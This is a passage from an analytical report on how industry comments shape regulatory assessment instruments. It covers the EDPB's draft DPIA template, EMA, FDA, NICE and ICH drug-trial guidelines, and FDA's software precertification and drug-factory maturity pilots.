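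On the action plan, Bitkom pointed out that Article 35(7) requires a company only to identify the measures it envisages, not who will carry them out or when. DOT Europe argued that such details belong in companies' project management tools because plans change constantly. But a company may never put a safeguard in place if nobody is responsible for it and it has no deadline. CEDPO proposed a shorter plan that would still include the measure, the person or department responsible, the timeframe and the effect on the remaining risk. That would reduce paperwork while keeping the facts an authority needs to check whether the company did what it promised.

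The proposal for executive approval was also unpopular. Afep said that a managing director or CEO would rarely, if ever, make such a decision. Bitkom suggested instead requiring companies to involve the local DPO, who could report remaining risks to management. The GDPR already requires a company with a DPO to seek that person's advice, so Bitkom's change would remove a new requirement and add little. Unlike a director, a DPO can advise against tracking the drivers but cannot cancel it. The European Banking Federation made the milder request that each company decide who approves its assessments.

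Some requests would have made the form more demanding. The draft puts the right to have data corrected and the right to have it deleted in one row, and Bitkom wanted separate rows because the grouping could hide gaps. The delivery company, for example, could explain how it corrects a driver's records without mentioning that it has no way to delete old ones.

The European Banking Federation wanted companies to record the DPO's advice in full, give reasons whenever they rejected it, justify how long they keep data for each purpose, and flag data about criminal convictions. CEDPO also wanted companies to give reasons for rejecting the DPO's advice, and it asked for a short prompt about the use of AI.

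With these requests, the associations sought to make parts of the template stricter. But, as in the Canadian mining programme, the requirements that become stricter may be the ones that are easiest to meet. Separate rows for each right give a company only a few more lines to fill in, while data-quality metrics may require it to measure something new. Recording why it rejected the DPO's advice could be riskier for the company, because an authority could later use the record against it.

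Some criticism would also improve the risk analysis. In the draft, companies list their initial safeguards and discuss their effectiveness before identifying the risks. Video Games Europe asked how a company could judge safeguards against risks it had not yet identified. Bitkom objected that the security section had no clear link to specific risks.

The Article 29 Working Party had made much the same objection to the energy industry's smart-meter template in 2013. The EDPB's draft does match safeguards to risks, but only the extra safeguards a company adds after its first risk assessment.

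On coverage, IAB Europe and BSA were concerned about how the draft presents nine criteria from the authorities' 2017 guidelines, such as large-scale use of data or the use of new technology. Under the guidelines, a project that meets two criteria will usually need a DPIA, although one can be enough. The draft lists the criteria as tick-boxes without explaining this, so a company might conclude that one is always enough. The delivery company meets at least two anyway, because it would systematically monitor employees, whom the guidelines class as vulnerable.

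Bitkom and Video Games Europe warned in nearly identical sentences that the template could "inadvertently lead to DPIAs becoming overly prescriptive". DOT Europe and BSA used similar wording to object to an unnecessary inventory of features outside an assessment's scope. The wording alone does not show whether one association copied another or they all worked from a shared text. The EDPB should still be careful about counting the matching passages as independent complaints.

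### Long forms and risk analysis

The trade associations mainly argued that a long form could make assessments worse, because staff who spend their time on version histories and lists of servers have less time to consider how the project could hurt people. DOT Europe warned of assessments that are "formally compliant but substantively hollow". IAB Europe pointed out that the explainer openly accepts some repetition between sections. Afep noted that necessity and proportionality, which it considers the heart of a DPIA, take up one page of eighteen.

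The explainer answers part of this complaint. It advises companies to write concisely and to expand only where the form requires it. They can refer to existing documents for their analyses of other uses of the data and of their legitimate interests, and for the details of the action plan. They can also keep a detailed inventory of equipment elsewhere. They usually don't have to list small or easily replaced items, so the EDPB does not expect the delivery company to list every driver's phone.

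But the explainer does not as clearly allow companies to refer to the documents many of them already have on security measures, supplier contracts or schedules for deleting data. The European Banking Federation wanted this to be allowed as long as others could trace the information. That would save work without removing evidence, provided that the authority could get the documents.

The section on compliance is about six pages long, compared with about three for necessity, proportionality and risk together. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the compliance section is a list of legal grounds that the EDPB has provided for companies to tick. The blank table for risks takes up only half a page but may take a week to fill in properly.

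The associations also complained that the form turns a DPIA into a general check on compliance. Bitkom listed the fourth element the law requires in a DPIA as measures to address risks. Afep quoted the fuller wording, which includes mechanisms "to demonstrate compliance with this Regulation". The EDPB therefore has some basis in the GDPR for asking about compliance, although that does not mean every safeguard needs a status label.

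None of the seven associations offered evidence that long forms lead to poorer analysis. They did not submit completed assessments, record how long the form took to fill in or compare it with a shorter one. Their argument is plausible, and the EDPB could test it by having several teams assess the same project, half using the full form and half a shorter one. Independent reviewers could then count the serious risks each team found.

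d.pia.lab also warned that a DPIA should not become a mere compliance exercise, but its solution was very different. It recommended involving the people affected throughout the assessment, and asked the EDPB to encourage companies to publish the outcomes, with public repositories where anyone could find them. It also wanted clearer criteria for judging how severe a risk is and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. A driver might think of the clinic visits long before a lawyer at head office did.

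The industry mostly wanted less consultation. The European Banking Federation said that consulting people was difficult for a bank with a very large customer base, and asked for a clear statement that not every assessment requires it. This objection is weaker for the delivery company, which could easily consult its drivers.

BSA objected to the requirement to show that no less intrusive means would achieve the same aim, because a company would have to document the alternatives it rejected. But the law already requires an assessment of necessity. The delivery company probably could not show that it needs to track drivers all day without considering whether tracking them only near each address would be enough.

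Five of the associations also wanted the EDPB to make clear that companies need not publish their assessments, mainly because these could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. The EDPB had already accepted in the explainer that companies should not publish sensitive information. Video Games Europe acknowledged that a company might choose to publish a summary or conclusion, which is close to what d.pia.lab proposed. A summary would let outsiders notice a missing risk, but it might be too brief to show whether the safeguards were adequate.

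### How the template could become official

The template may become influential even if it remains voluntary. Once the EDPB finalises it, the national data protection authorities plan to adopt it as their only template or align their own with it. The European Banking Federation expected it to become a de facto standard. Video Games Europe complained that companies using it would still face stricter national rules, with no guarantee that they had done enough.

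The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify EU digital law, would give the template a legal basis, which Article 35 does not currently provide. IAB Europe explains that the EDPB would send the Commission a common template and method for DPIAs. The Commission could then revise the template and adopt it through an implementing act, a binding measure that puts an EU law into practice. Companies that failed to persuade the EDPB to drop a question could try again with the Commission.

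The EDPB would also propose EU-wide lists of activities that do and don't require a DPIA. These lists could matter more than the template, since a company whose activity is exempt would not have to answer its questions. BSA, DOT Europe and Afep supported the planned changes to Article 35, even though all three wanted the template to remain voluntary. EU-wide lists would help companies that now have to follow different national ones. IAB Europe also welcomed the idea, but did not want the lists to require assessments that national authorities don't already require.

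Another part of the proposal could have reduced coverage without changing Article 35. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a new definition under which information would not be personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person. A shop that sold a jacket with a working radio tag but kept no record of the buyer might then have had no duty to do a DPIA. EDRi (2026) argued for a broader approach that includes identifying people by linking datasets.

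The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that the member states had agreed on their position on the Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they chose to keep the existing definition of personal data. The Council and the European Parliament must agree on a text before the proposal can become law. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of the Parliament. On 6 October, Ströbele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) that the Parliament's political camps were still far from agreement.

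## Drug-trial guidelines: who comments and what changes

Nobody can yet compare the EDPB's 2026 template with a final version, but drug regulators have published drafts and final versions of their guidelines for decades, often with the comments they received. Many of these guidelines advise companies on how to design trials that test whether a new medicine works.

A company that wants to sell a new drug has to convince a regulator such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law describes the necessary proof only in general terms. In the United States, for example, a company must supply "substantial evidence" that its drug is effective, and FDA's draft guideline *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains how to do so. More detailed guidelines on particular illnesses recommend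 how long a trial should last, which patients it should include, what it should compare the drug with and what should count as an improvement.

These choices can decide whether a drug passes. An antidepressant that works for two months and then wears off would probably succeed in a six-week trial and fail in a one-year trial. One that works better than a placebo (a dummy pill) but worse than the drugs already on sale would look good in a trial against a placebo alone and much less good in a trial that included one of those drugs. A guideline on trial design is an assessment instrument because it sets out for companies what evidence will count.

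Companies may depart from the guidelines. In its *Draft Report and Plan on Best Practices for Guidance* (2024), FDA notes that guidance generally creates no legally enforceable duties. But following the guidelines is much safer, because a company that chooses its own design could spend years on a trial that the regulator then rejects. Boesen, Gøtzsche and Ioannidis (2021), in *EMA and FDA psychiatric drug trial guidelines*, cite FDA's policy that applications conforming to current guidance "should be considered acceptable".

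### How EMA and FDA collect comments

EMA takes comments at three points. First, a member of one of its expert groups, called working parties, writes a short concept paper that sets out the problem. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *EU Guidance on Guidance*, this paper may discuss options but should not recommend solutions. Anyone can comment on it for two or three months. The working party then drafts the guideline and usually allows three to six months for comments. It revises the draft, and EMA's main committee on human medicines adopts it. People can still comment after adoption, but the guideline is by then official.

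FDA has two levels of guidance, as Schneider (2024) explains in *Industry advises FDA not to issue more guidances without public comment*. Level 1 covers new interpretations of the law, policy changes, and complex or controversial subjects. FDA normally publishes Level 1 guidance as a draft and allows about 60 days for comments. Level 2 covers existing practices and minor changes, and FDA can apply it immediately and take comments afterwards.

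Companies can also get involved before an FDA draft exists. The 2019 edition of FDA's rules on guidance allows the agency to seek or accept early input, for example at workshops, and outsiders may submit their own drafts. A comparison of FDA's draft with the final version would miss any influence companies had at this stage.

In January 2024, FDA suggested issuing more Level 1 guidance without waiting for comments. Several industry associations objected, including PhRMA, which represents large drug companies in the United States. PhRMA also asked FDA to summarise the comments it received, explain how it dealt with them and show what it changed. EMA already publishes the comments on many of its guidelines together with its replies. If FDA did what PhRMA asked, outsiders could more easily see how often FDA made the changes PhRMA requested.

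PhRMA's other complaint was that some guidance remains a draft for years. FDA published its draft on substantial evidence in December 2019 and replaced it with a second draft in June 2026. A software comparison of the two shows 205 replacements, 65 insertions and 100 deletions, but these totals are weak evidence of whether the second draft is stricter.

The written comments are also only part of what companies tell FDA. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Experts recommend being tactful, concise, and evidentiary when submitting guidance comments*, reports what industry staff said on a conference panel. Kristy Lupejkis of PhRMA said that its letters stay broadly supportive even when it is in "severe opposition" to a draft, and that the hardest conversations happen elsewhere. Steve Berman of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), another trade association, said that BIO sometimes leaves valid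 points out of a letter because of the political climate. The letters may therefore understate the changes the industry wanted.

### Who comments on psychiatric drug guidelines

Boesen and colleagues looked for every EMA and FDA guideline on designing the main trials of a psychiatric drug. They found 18 guidelines, 13 from EMA and five from FDA. Comments were available for ten. The researchers counted 70 commenters, although some organisations appear more than once because they commented on several guidelines. They searched for each commenter's financial ties to the drug industry.

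| Kind of commenter | Number of commenters | Number of comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 38 (54%) | 640 (68%) |
| Outside the industry but with financial ties to it | 18 (26%) | 243 (26%) |
| Independent | 6 (9%) | 44 (5%) |
| Unclear | 8 (11%) | 20 (2%) |

The researchers could not match 67 of the 1,014 comments to a commenter, so the percentages in the last column are shares of the other 947. Industry commenters made about 17 comments each on average, and independent commenters about seven. The drug company Lundbeck and the European drug industry's trade association, EFPIA, each commented on five of the six EMA guidelines for which comments were available.

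The researchers set no minimum amount for the second category, so a patient group that had received one small grant from a drug company would count as having ties. That could exaggerate how many commenters had a real stake in helping the industry. But even if all 18 had been independent, industry would still have made about two-thirds of the comments.

Boesen and colleagues also criticised what the guidelines recommended. For depression, EMA suggested short-term trials of four to eight weeks and FDA six to eight, although both also recommended a six-month design for longer-term effects. Most of EMA's guidelines excluded many patients who had a second psychiatric illness. Its guideline on obsessive-compulsive disorder recommended enrolling patients with that disorder alone, although it stated that 75 to 84% of people with the disorder have another psychiatric illness at some point. A drug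 could therefore pass such a trial without evidence on whether it helps most of the people who will take it.

In its guideline on opioid addiction, FDA acknowledged "great public health interest" in outcomes such as overdose and death. It added that measuring them could require larger trials than companies usually run. The researchers took this as a sign that FDA had put the applicants' interests first. FDA may also have judged that insisting on such trials would make patients wait too long for a new treatment.

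None of this shows that the comments weakened the guidelines. The researchers counted who commented but did not compare the drafts with the final versions, because they thought that would be too subjective. Their figures also suggest that industry's share of commenters is a poor guide to strictness. Industry made up 66% of the commenters on EMA's guidelines and 41% on FDA's. Yet EMA mostly recommended comparing a new drug with both a placebo and an existing drug, a harder test than the placebo comparison FDA mostly recommended. On patients with a second illness, FDA's guidelines were more demanding.

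The researchers also asked whether the people who wrote the guidelines had ties to the industry. FDA told them that its own staff write its guidance and generally may not hold financial interests in the companies it regulates, although some may hold up to $15,000. EMA relies on outside experts, so in February 2020 the researchers requested the experts' declarations of interests.

*Requesting conflicts of interest declarations from the European Medicines Agency* (Boesen, Gøtzsche and Ioannidis, 2024) describes a request to the agency (EMA) for declarations relating to 13 guidelines. The first documents arrived after two years and nine months, and the researchers received declarations for three of the guidelines. They withdrew the rest of the request when EMA warned of a long wait for the ten older ones. Between 14% and 18% of the members of EMA's main committee had financial ties to drug companies.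 Two members had ties to companies that had commented on the schizophrenia guideline, and one had previously worked for Lundbeck on two schizophrenia drugs.

But the main committee only adopts the guidelines. The working party writes them and decides what to do with the comments, and EMA sent no declarations for the working party's members. The researchers admitted that they had not specified which groups they meant. They did find declarations for the eight members of the current working party, none of whom had a financial tie to industry by the researchers' definition. That is reassuring about the current members but is not evidence about the people who wrote the earlier guidelines.

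### What changed after 183 consultations at NICE

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on, among other things, whether doctors should use particular medical procedures. In *Public consultation changes guidance on the use of health‐care interventions*, Campbell, Tabiri‐Essuman and colleagues (2016) compared 183 guidance drafts, on which NICE had consulted between 2009 and 2014, with the final versions. The researchers all worked for NICE or were on placement there, and Campbell had chaired the committee that wrote the guidance.

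NICE changed the text after 136 of the 183 consultations (74.3%). Most often it corrected or expanded the description of the procedure, the illness or the evidence. It reworded the main recommendation in 16 cases (8.7%) and moved the procedure to a different category in five (2.7%).

The category matters most to a company whose device surgeons need for the procedure. From least to most strict, the four categories are use under normal arrangements, use under special arrangements (such as closer follow-up of patients), use only in research, and no use at all. The five changes were as follows:

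| Draft | Final version | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research only | Normal arrangements | Looser |
| Research only | Special arrangements for some conditions | Looser |
| Special arrangements | Normal arrangements | Looser |
| Special arrangements | Normal arrangements | Looser |
| Normal for some conditions, special for others | Special arrangements only | Stricter |

Four of the five changes loosened the guidance, but five cases are too few to establish a pattern. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, at least four would have loosened it about 19% of the time.

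It is also unclear who asked for the changes. Device companies were 75 of the 853 respondents, or 8.8%. Health professionals and their societies made up more than two-thirds, and a surgeon who already uses a procedure may want NICE to approve it as much as the manufacturer does. Campbell and colleagues had no record of the committee's reasons. After 41 consultations, NICE considered extra studies that respondents had sent in, so it could have loosened a recommendation because there was better evidence that the procedure worked.

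The 8.8% figure could also understate the industry's influence. The study sorted respondents by type but did not report whether any of the doctors had received money from device companies. Boesen and colleagues tried to identify such ties for psychiatric drugs. The device industry also had a representative on the 25-member committee.

Still, far more patients and doctors commented on NICE's drafts than on the psychiatric guidelines. One reason may be that NICE contacts specialist societies, patient organisations and manufacturers when a consultation opens. Boesen and colleagues could not tell whether EMA invited anyone in particular. The subject probably mattered too. The NICE draft with the most respondents, 82, was about widening the neck veins of people with multiple sclerosis, a treatment patients could have strong views about without knowing anything about trial design.

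### Business comments on American rules

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) tested more directly whether businesses get what they ask for, by analysing almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. The imbalance that Boesen and colleagues found would be worrying if the same were true of drug guidelines. However, Yackee and Yackee studied binding rules from several fields, and an agency may treat comments on technical guidance differently.

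Later studies mostly agree that business has an advantage. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations that the White House reviewed before agencies issued them. A rule was more likely to change during the review when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* describes an analysis of more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the US financial markets regulator proposed between 1995 and 2024. The views of well-resourced commenters tended to appear in the final rules, and also in the proposals, which were written before the consultation began.

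The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* is more cautious, reporting that past studies have tended to link business comments to little meaningful change between the proposed and final rule. Both accounts could be right if companies do most of their persuading before an agency publishes its proposal.

Agencies' responses also depend on the kind of change requested. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, but much less often when they wanted a different policy. NICE's revisions followed a similar pattern, with many corrections to the text and few new recommendations. A consultation with a high overall rate of change may therefore mostly make guidelines easier to use without changing how strict they are.

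### Following drug companies' requests into the final text

To find out whether companies weaken trial guidelines, researchers would have to follow each request from the comment letter to the final version. Nobody seems to have done this for many drug guidelines, but there are individual cases.

In 2017, EMA revised its guideline on first-in-human drug trials after a volunteer died in a trial of a drug made by Bial. Taylor (2017), in *European Regulatory Roundup*, compared the industry's comments with EMA's replies. EFPIA and the drug company Merck said the draft was too prescriptive. EFPIA also warned that it could slow the development of medicines and lead to the unnecessary use of animals, and objected that it went beyond existing international guidelines. EMA rejected these objections but agreed to address the guideline to more people, including the doctors who run the trials and the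 ethics committees that approve them. This probably made the guideline more useful without lowering the standard.

FDA also turned down a request about non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The result depends on how much worse the new drug is allowed to be. If an existing antibiotic cures 80% of patients and the permitted difference is 10 percentage points, the new one passes when the trial rules out a cure rate below 70%. If the permitted difference is 5 points, the trial has to rule out a cure rate below 75%.

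The industry complained that FDA's 2010 draft defined this margin vaguely and subjectively. FDA kept its definition, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*. A precise definition would have been easier to use, but it would also have left FDA less freedom to demand a stricter, narrower margin for a deadly disease.

Companies had more success with FDA's guidance on label comprehension studies, which test whether ordinary shoppers understand the labels of nonprescription medicines. Pink Sheet's *Label Comprehension Guidance May Improve Switch Outlook* reports that FDA replaced several strict recommendations with more flexible ones. But experts thought companies might now need much larger and more expensive studies.

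Journalists are more likely to write about a dramatic refusal or concession than about many small edits, so these cases may be unrepresentative. Software could help researchers study more guidelines. For example, *Textual analysis of sugar industry influence* (Stuckler, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) used a program that places documents on a scale based on the words they contain. It compared the World Health Organization's draft and final guidelines on sugar with submissions from seven organisations related to the sugar industry and ten public health organisations.

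The guideline's score moved from 0.25 to 0.24, a tiny shift towards the industry. The researchers linked the shift to more frequent use of "low" to describe the quality of evidence. A program like this could process hundreds of drug guidelines. But if a regulator changed the minimum length of a trial from "12 months" to "6 months", the score would hardly move, so someone would still have to read the passages that set the standard.

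### How industry and regulators draft together at the ICH

Companies help draft some guidelines through their industry associations. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests for each market. Regulators from several other countries and more industry associations have since joined.

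An ICH guideline goes through five steps:

1. A working group of experts from the regulators and the industry writes a technical document that they can all accept.
2. The ICH's members, including the industry associations, confirm that they agree on the document. The regulators then endorse a draft guideline based on it.
3. Each regulator publishes the draft for comment in its own region, and the working group considers the comments and revises the text.
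4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own procedures.

The industry has no vote on adoption, but it takes part in most of the earlier steps. In the radio-tag framework, by contrast, the industry wrote the text and the authorities judged it afterwards. ICH regulators can object to a weak passage while the group is still writing. But by the time they vote on the guideline, their experts have spent years negotiating it with the industry's experts, so they are less likely to reject it outright.

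During consultation, people outside the working group can comment on a draft guideline, but the group helps decide what to do with their comments. When FDA published an ICH draft on chemicals that can leak into medicines from their packaging, it said that both FDA and the ICH working group would consider the comments.

### How long to test drugs on animals

The length of animal toxicity studies became one of the ICH's most disputed subjects. Before people take a drug for months or years, the company gives it to animals every day and examines them for damage. It normally uses a rodent, usually the rat, and a second species such as the dog. Regulators in the United States and Europe used to expect studies of different lengths.

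| Animals | United States before the ICH | Europe before the ICH | ICH standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rodents | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Other species | 12 months | 6 months | 9 months |

The ICH parties agreed on six months for rodents in the early 1990s but disagreed for longer about other species. The regulators reviewed past studies in which animals had shown new kinds of damage after the sixth month, and the ICH settled on nine months in a 1998 guideline, S4.

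For companies applying in the United States, both studies became shorter. In Europe, the rodent study stayed the same and the study in other species became longer on paper, but the guideline allowed Europe to keep accepting six months. FDA said that 12 months might still be more appropriate for some drugs, such as the first of a new type. The new standard was therefore looser than the old American one and, at most, slightly stricter than the old European one.

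In *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), the sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued that the ICH's changes to toxicology testing lowered standards, and that regulators and large drug companies had used the language of innovation and scientific progress to justify them. The ICH had said shorter testing would benefit patients by getting them new drugs sooner, but Abraham and Reed found it highly implausible that patients gained from the reductions.

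Defenders of the change reply that the ICH removed tests that gave regulators almost no information. If rats that are healthy after six months are nearly always healthy after 12, the extra six months use up animals and delay the drug without protecting anyone. Rats also live only two or three years, so six months is a much larger part of a rat's life than of a dog's. Companies usually also have to test drugs meant for long-term use in a separate two-year cancer study in rats, which could reveal some of the damage that a shorter toxicity study missed.

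An invented example illustrates the dispute. Suppose companies had tested 100 drugs on dogs for 12 months. Seven caused a new kind of damage between the sixth and ninth months, three did so only after the ninth, and the other 90 caused no new kind after the sixth. A six-month study would miss the late damage from ten drugs, and a nine-month study would miss it from three. The last three months of testing would be almost unnecessary if those three drugs caused only mild weight loss. But if one of them destroyed the liver, and the trials in people were too short to reveal it, the longer study could have saved lives.

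The regulators' compromise of nine months for dog studies counts partly against the claim that the longer tests were needless, since they would have had little reason to choose nine months if six had been enough. The compromise also makes Europe's continued acceptance of six months hard to justify on safety grounds. The case for shortening the rat studies is stronger. But companies owned most of the studies that could settle the question, so independent scientists had trouble checking either side's argument.

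Even if Abraham and Reed are right that the standard fell too far, it is hard to establish that the industry was responsible, and therefore hard to prove regulatory capture. Regulators also wanted to spare animals and end duplicate testing, and the joint drafting makes it difficult to tell whose idea a particular number was.

### The 2025–26 consultation on patient preferences

In November 2025, the ICH released E22, a draft guideline on patient preference studies, and regulators in Europe and North America invited comments on it. In these studies, researchers ask patients which risks they would accept in return for which benefits. The results can help a regulator decide whether a drug's side effects are tolerable.

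RAPS's *Pharmaceutical industry urges ICH to expand E22 guideline to cover caregiver input* reports that companies and trade associations told FDA the guideline should also cover caregivers' views, for example when the patient is a small child. PhRMA and BIO wanted definitions of terms such as "patient experience data". Both belong to the ICH, so they could appoint experts to its working groups and then comment on the result like any member of the public.

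In June 2026, EMA published *Overview of comments received* (2026), a table listing each commenter's name, the relevant lines of the draft, the reason for the comment and the proposed change. It has no column for replies, so readers cannot see which requests the regulators found convincing. ACRO, an association of companies that run trials for drug manufacturers, suggested that the guideline acknowledge the growing role of digital research platforms, which some of its members presumably sell or use.

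The definitions would make the guideline easier to use. Including caregivers would widen the evidence a company could submit. That seems reasonable when the patient is a two-year-old, but it could cause trouble if a parent would accept a risk that the child would not.

A request from the Danish drug company Leo Pharma is harder to classify. According to RAPS's *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies*, the company wanted the guideline to distinguish between patients who have already tried treatments and those who have not, because the two groups often differ in how much risk they will accept. Suppose a skin drug causes a serious infection in 1 of every 100 patients. People who have never been treated might refuse it, while people for whom three other drugs have failed might take it. An average across both groups would describe neither, so separate results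 would be more informative. Separate results would also help a company win approval for a risky drug that the average patient would turn down. A regulator could accept the request and still protect previously untreated patients by approving the drug only for those who have already tried the alternatives.

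## FDA assessments tried out on volunteer companies

Drug companies influence trial guidelines mainly by negotiating and commenting on the text. FDA has also tested draft assessments on volunteer companies and revised them based on the results. It did this in the Software Precertification pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2022, and in the Quality Management Maturity programme for drug factories, which is still running.

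### Certifying companies that make medical software

Some phone apps, such as those that help people with diabetes work out their insulin dose, are medical devices under the law. FDA reviews many devices one product at a time before companies can sell them. FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a working plan for the pilot, points out that companies change physical devices every few months or years but software every few weeks or months.

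FDA planned to assess the company first, looking for excellence in product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture", which meant looking for problems before they hurt anyone. FDA would then certify the company at one of two levels. A company with little experience could reach Level 1 and sell certain lower-risk software without a review. A company with a proven record could reach Level 2 and also skip the review for some moderate-risk software. Other products would get a shorter review than usual, and FDA would monitor how products performed after launch.

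The plan let each company choose the measures that best showed its excellence. In one of FDA's examples, a company counted how often old bugs came back after an update, which is clearly relevant to safety. In another, the main measures were how quickly the company brought changes to market and whether users' reactions to new features were mostly positive. An insulin app could do well on both of those measures while giving some patients the wrong dose, although the company in the example also tracked critical defects and complaints.

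Each company could also choose which part of its business to put forward, because FDA reasoned that different units of a large company may work very differently. But this would also let a company put forward its best team and withhold the others.

### How nine companies shaped the appraisal

More than 100 companies applied to join the pilot. According to Applied Clinical Trials, FDA picked nine that differed in size, business and product risk: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

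FDA limited the pilot to nine companies because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies for identical information. FDA's closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), lists the small number of participants among the reasons the agency had few devices to test.

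FDA began without a scoring sheet. Under its engagement plan, the participating companies supplied their own measures of excellence, which the agency and the companies then combined. The agency also agreed with each company on which products and teams to examine, according to its mid-year update (FDA, 2019). The appraisals took three or four days, and the FDA teams included experts in software, medicine and compliance.

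In the first assessments, company staff mostly explained what they did. FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports that by September 2020 the agency was testing a version in which companies sent measurements beforehand to show that their methods worked. The pandemic was part of the reason for the change. This version took less time on site and required better evidence, so it was probably easier to use and stricter.

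The measurements were hard to compare because companies used different names and formulas for much the same thing. FDA collected more than 250 measures from the companies, public comments, a workshop and published research, and many of them overlapped. FDA sorted the measures into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security, but did not decide what result a company needed in any of them.

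FDA also tested whether an appraisal could support a decision about a product. Its staff wrote a mock appraisal summary and combined it with extracts from applications the agency had already reviewed. Experienced reviewers generally said they could reach a decision from this material. This is weak evidence, because reviewers can feel able to decide and still decide wrongly, and FDA did not report how often the mock decisions matched the original ones. When the agency later compared shortened reviews with full ones, the information reviewers needed to reach a comparable result varied.

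### Objections in Congress and the end of the pilot

In October 2018, three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to FDA about the pilot. They supported updating the rules for software but doubted that the agency had the legal authority for precertification (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Murray, Smith Press FDA on Oversight of Digital Health Devices*, 2018). They also asked how FDA would monitor products after sale and whether it had the capacity. In a passage quoted by MedTech Dive, they objected that the pilot concentrated on ways to shorten or eliminate review before sale.

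RAPS reports that members of the public also criticised the two levels of certification in comments on successive versions of the plan. FDA revised its descriptions of the levels in June 2018 and again in January 2019, but kept both.

The pilot did not expose patients to unreviewed software, because every product that companies wanted to sell still went through the normal review. FDA therefore never observed what would happen if a certified company could skip that review.

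FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, concluding that its approach was "not practical to implement" under current law. To use the approach officially, FDA had to rely on an existing procedure for new types of device. Any special requirements it set for a participant's product would have also applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. FDA also could not make participants provide information beyond what the law already required. It suggested that Congress change the law.

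But some of the problems FDA described had little to do with the law. The agency had run the first appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid restricting the design too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions about products. FDA also found that an appraisal of a company could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it needed to do more work to identify those for which an appraisal alone would be enough. These findings gave some support to the senators' worry about removing reviews.

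### Rating drug factories

FDA started the Quality Management Maturity programme because of drug shortages. In *CDER's Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program* (2023), the agency cites a federal task force which found that 62% of the drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 were linked to manufacturing or quality problems. The task force thought the market did not reward factories for doing more than the law required. A factory that keeps a second supplier ready has higher costs, and a hospital buying its drugs may never know about the extra protection.

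A public rating might give factories a reason to improve. Participation is voluntary, and the assessors are not the staff who inspect factories for violations. FDA says it will not use the assessments to judge whether a factory complies with the law.

Between October 2020 and March 2022, two contractors each tried their own version of the assessment. One assessed seven American factories that made finished drugs. The factories first scored themselves on 24 questions, then discussed their answers with the assessors. The other assessed eight foreign makers of active ingredients, using 66 questions and no self-scoring. Both used a scale from 1 to 5. Participants estimated that the process took about 100 hours of their time.

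Maguire, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from CDER's Quality Management Maturity Pilot Programs*, describe faults that a reader of the draft might have missed. Both contractors allowed 15 minutes per question, but some discussions needed longer. Some topics came up in several parts of the assessment, so a factory might lose points twice for one weakness. Some questions combined several others, and assessors had trouble applying complicated descriptions of the five levels.

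FDA then wrote its own prototype. It covers management's commitment to quality, plans for keeping production going in a crisis, the quality system, technical excellence, and how far employees can raise problems and suggest improvements. Twum (2026), in *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program*, gives a sample question about how a factory uses risk management in its decisions:

| Level | What the factory does |
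| --- | --- |
| 1 | It does not consider risk |
| 2 | It considers risk inconsistently |
| 3 | It considers risk systematically in commercial manufacturing |
| 4 | It considers risk systematically at every stage of a product's life |
| 5 | It has "optimized" risk-based decisions at every stage |

The line between levels 3 and 4 is fairly clear, since an assessor can check whether the factory also considered risk while developing the drug, but the one between 4 and 5 depends on what the assessor thinks "optimized" means. To limit differences in judgment, three assessors score each factory and resolve their disagreements, and a factory gets full credit only for answers it can support with evidence.

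### Three rounds of volunteers

In 2024, FDA assessed nine sites, including makers of brand-name and generic drugs and a testing laboratory. The assessments lasted five days. The weakest site averaged 2.4 across the five areas and the strongest 4.6. Employee engagement was among the highest-scoring areas, and technical excellence among the lowest.

Participants told FDA that the reports were useful but that parts of the protocol were repetitive. FDA's *Voluntary Quality Management Maturity Prototype Assessment Protocol Evaluation Program* (2025) says the agency responded by clarifying and shortening the protocol and updating the scoring guide. Twum adds that assessors had scored some questions inconsistently and that others needed simpler wording so that sites would give the right information.

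A second round, using the revised protocol, ran from September 2025 to April 2026. In *Voluntary Quality Management Maturity Prototype Assessment Protocol Evaluation Program* (2026), FDA invited up to nine more sites to apply for a third round by 13 April. After that deadline, FDA's web page *CDER Quality Management Maturity* still described the agency as establishing the programme. FDA does not appear to have published the second round's scores or any changes that resulted from it.

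The table sorts the main documented changes in both programmes by the four kinds of change.

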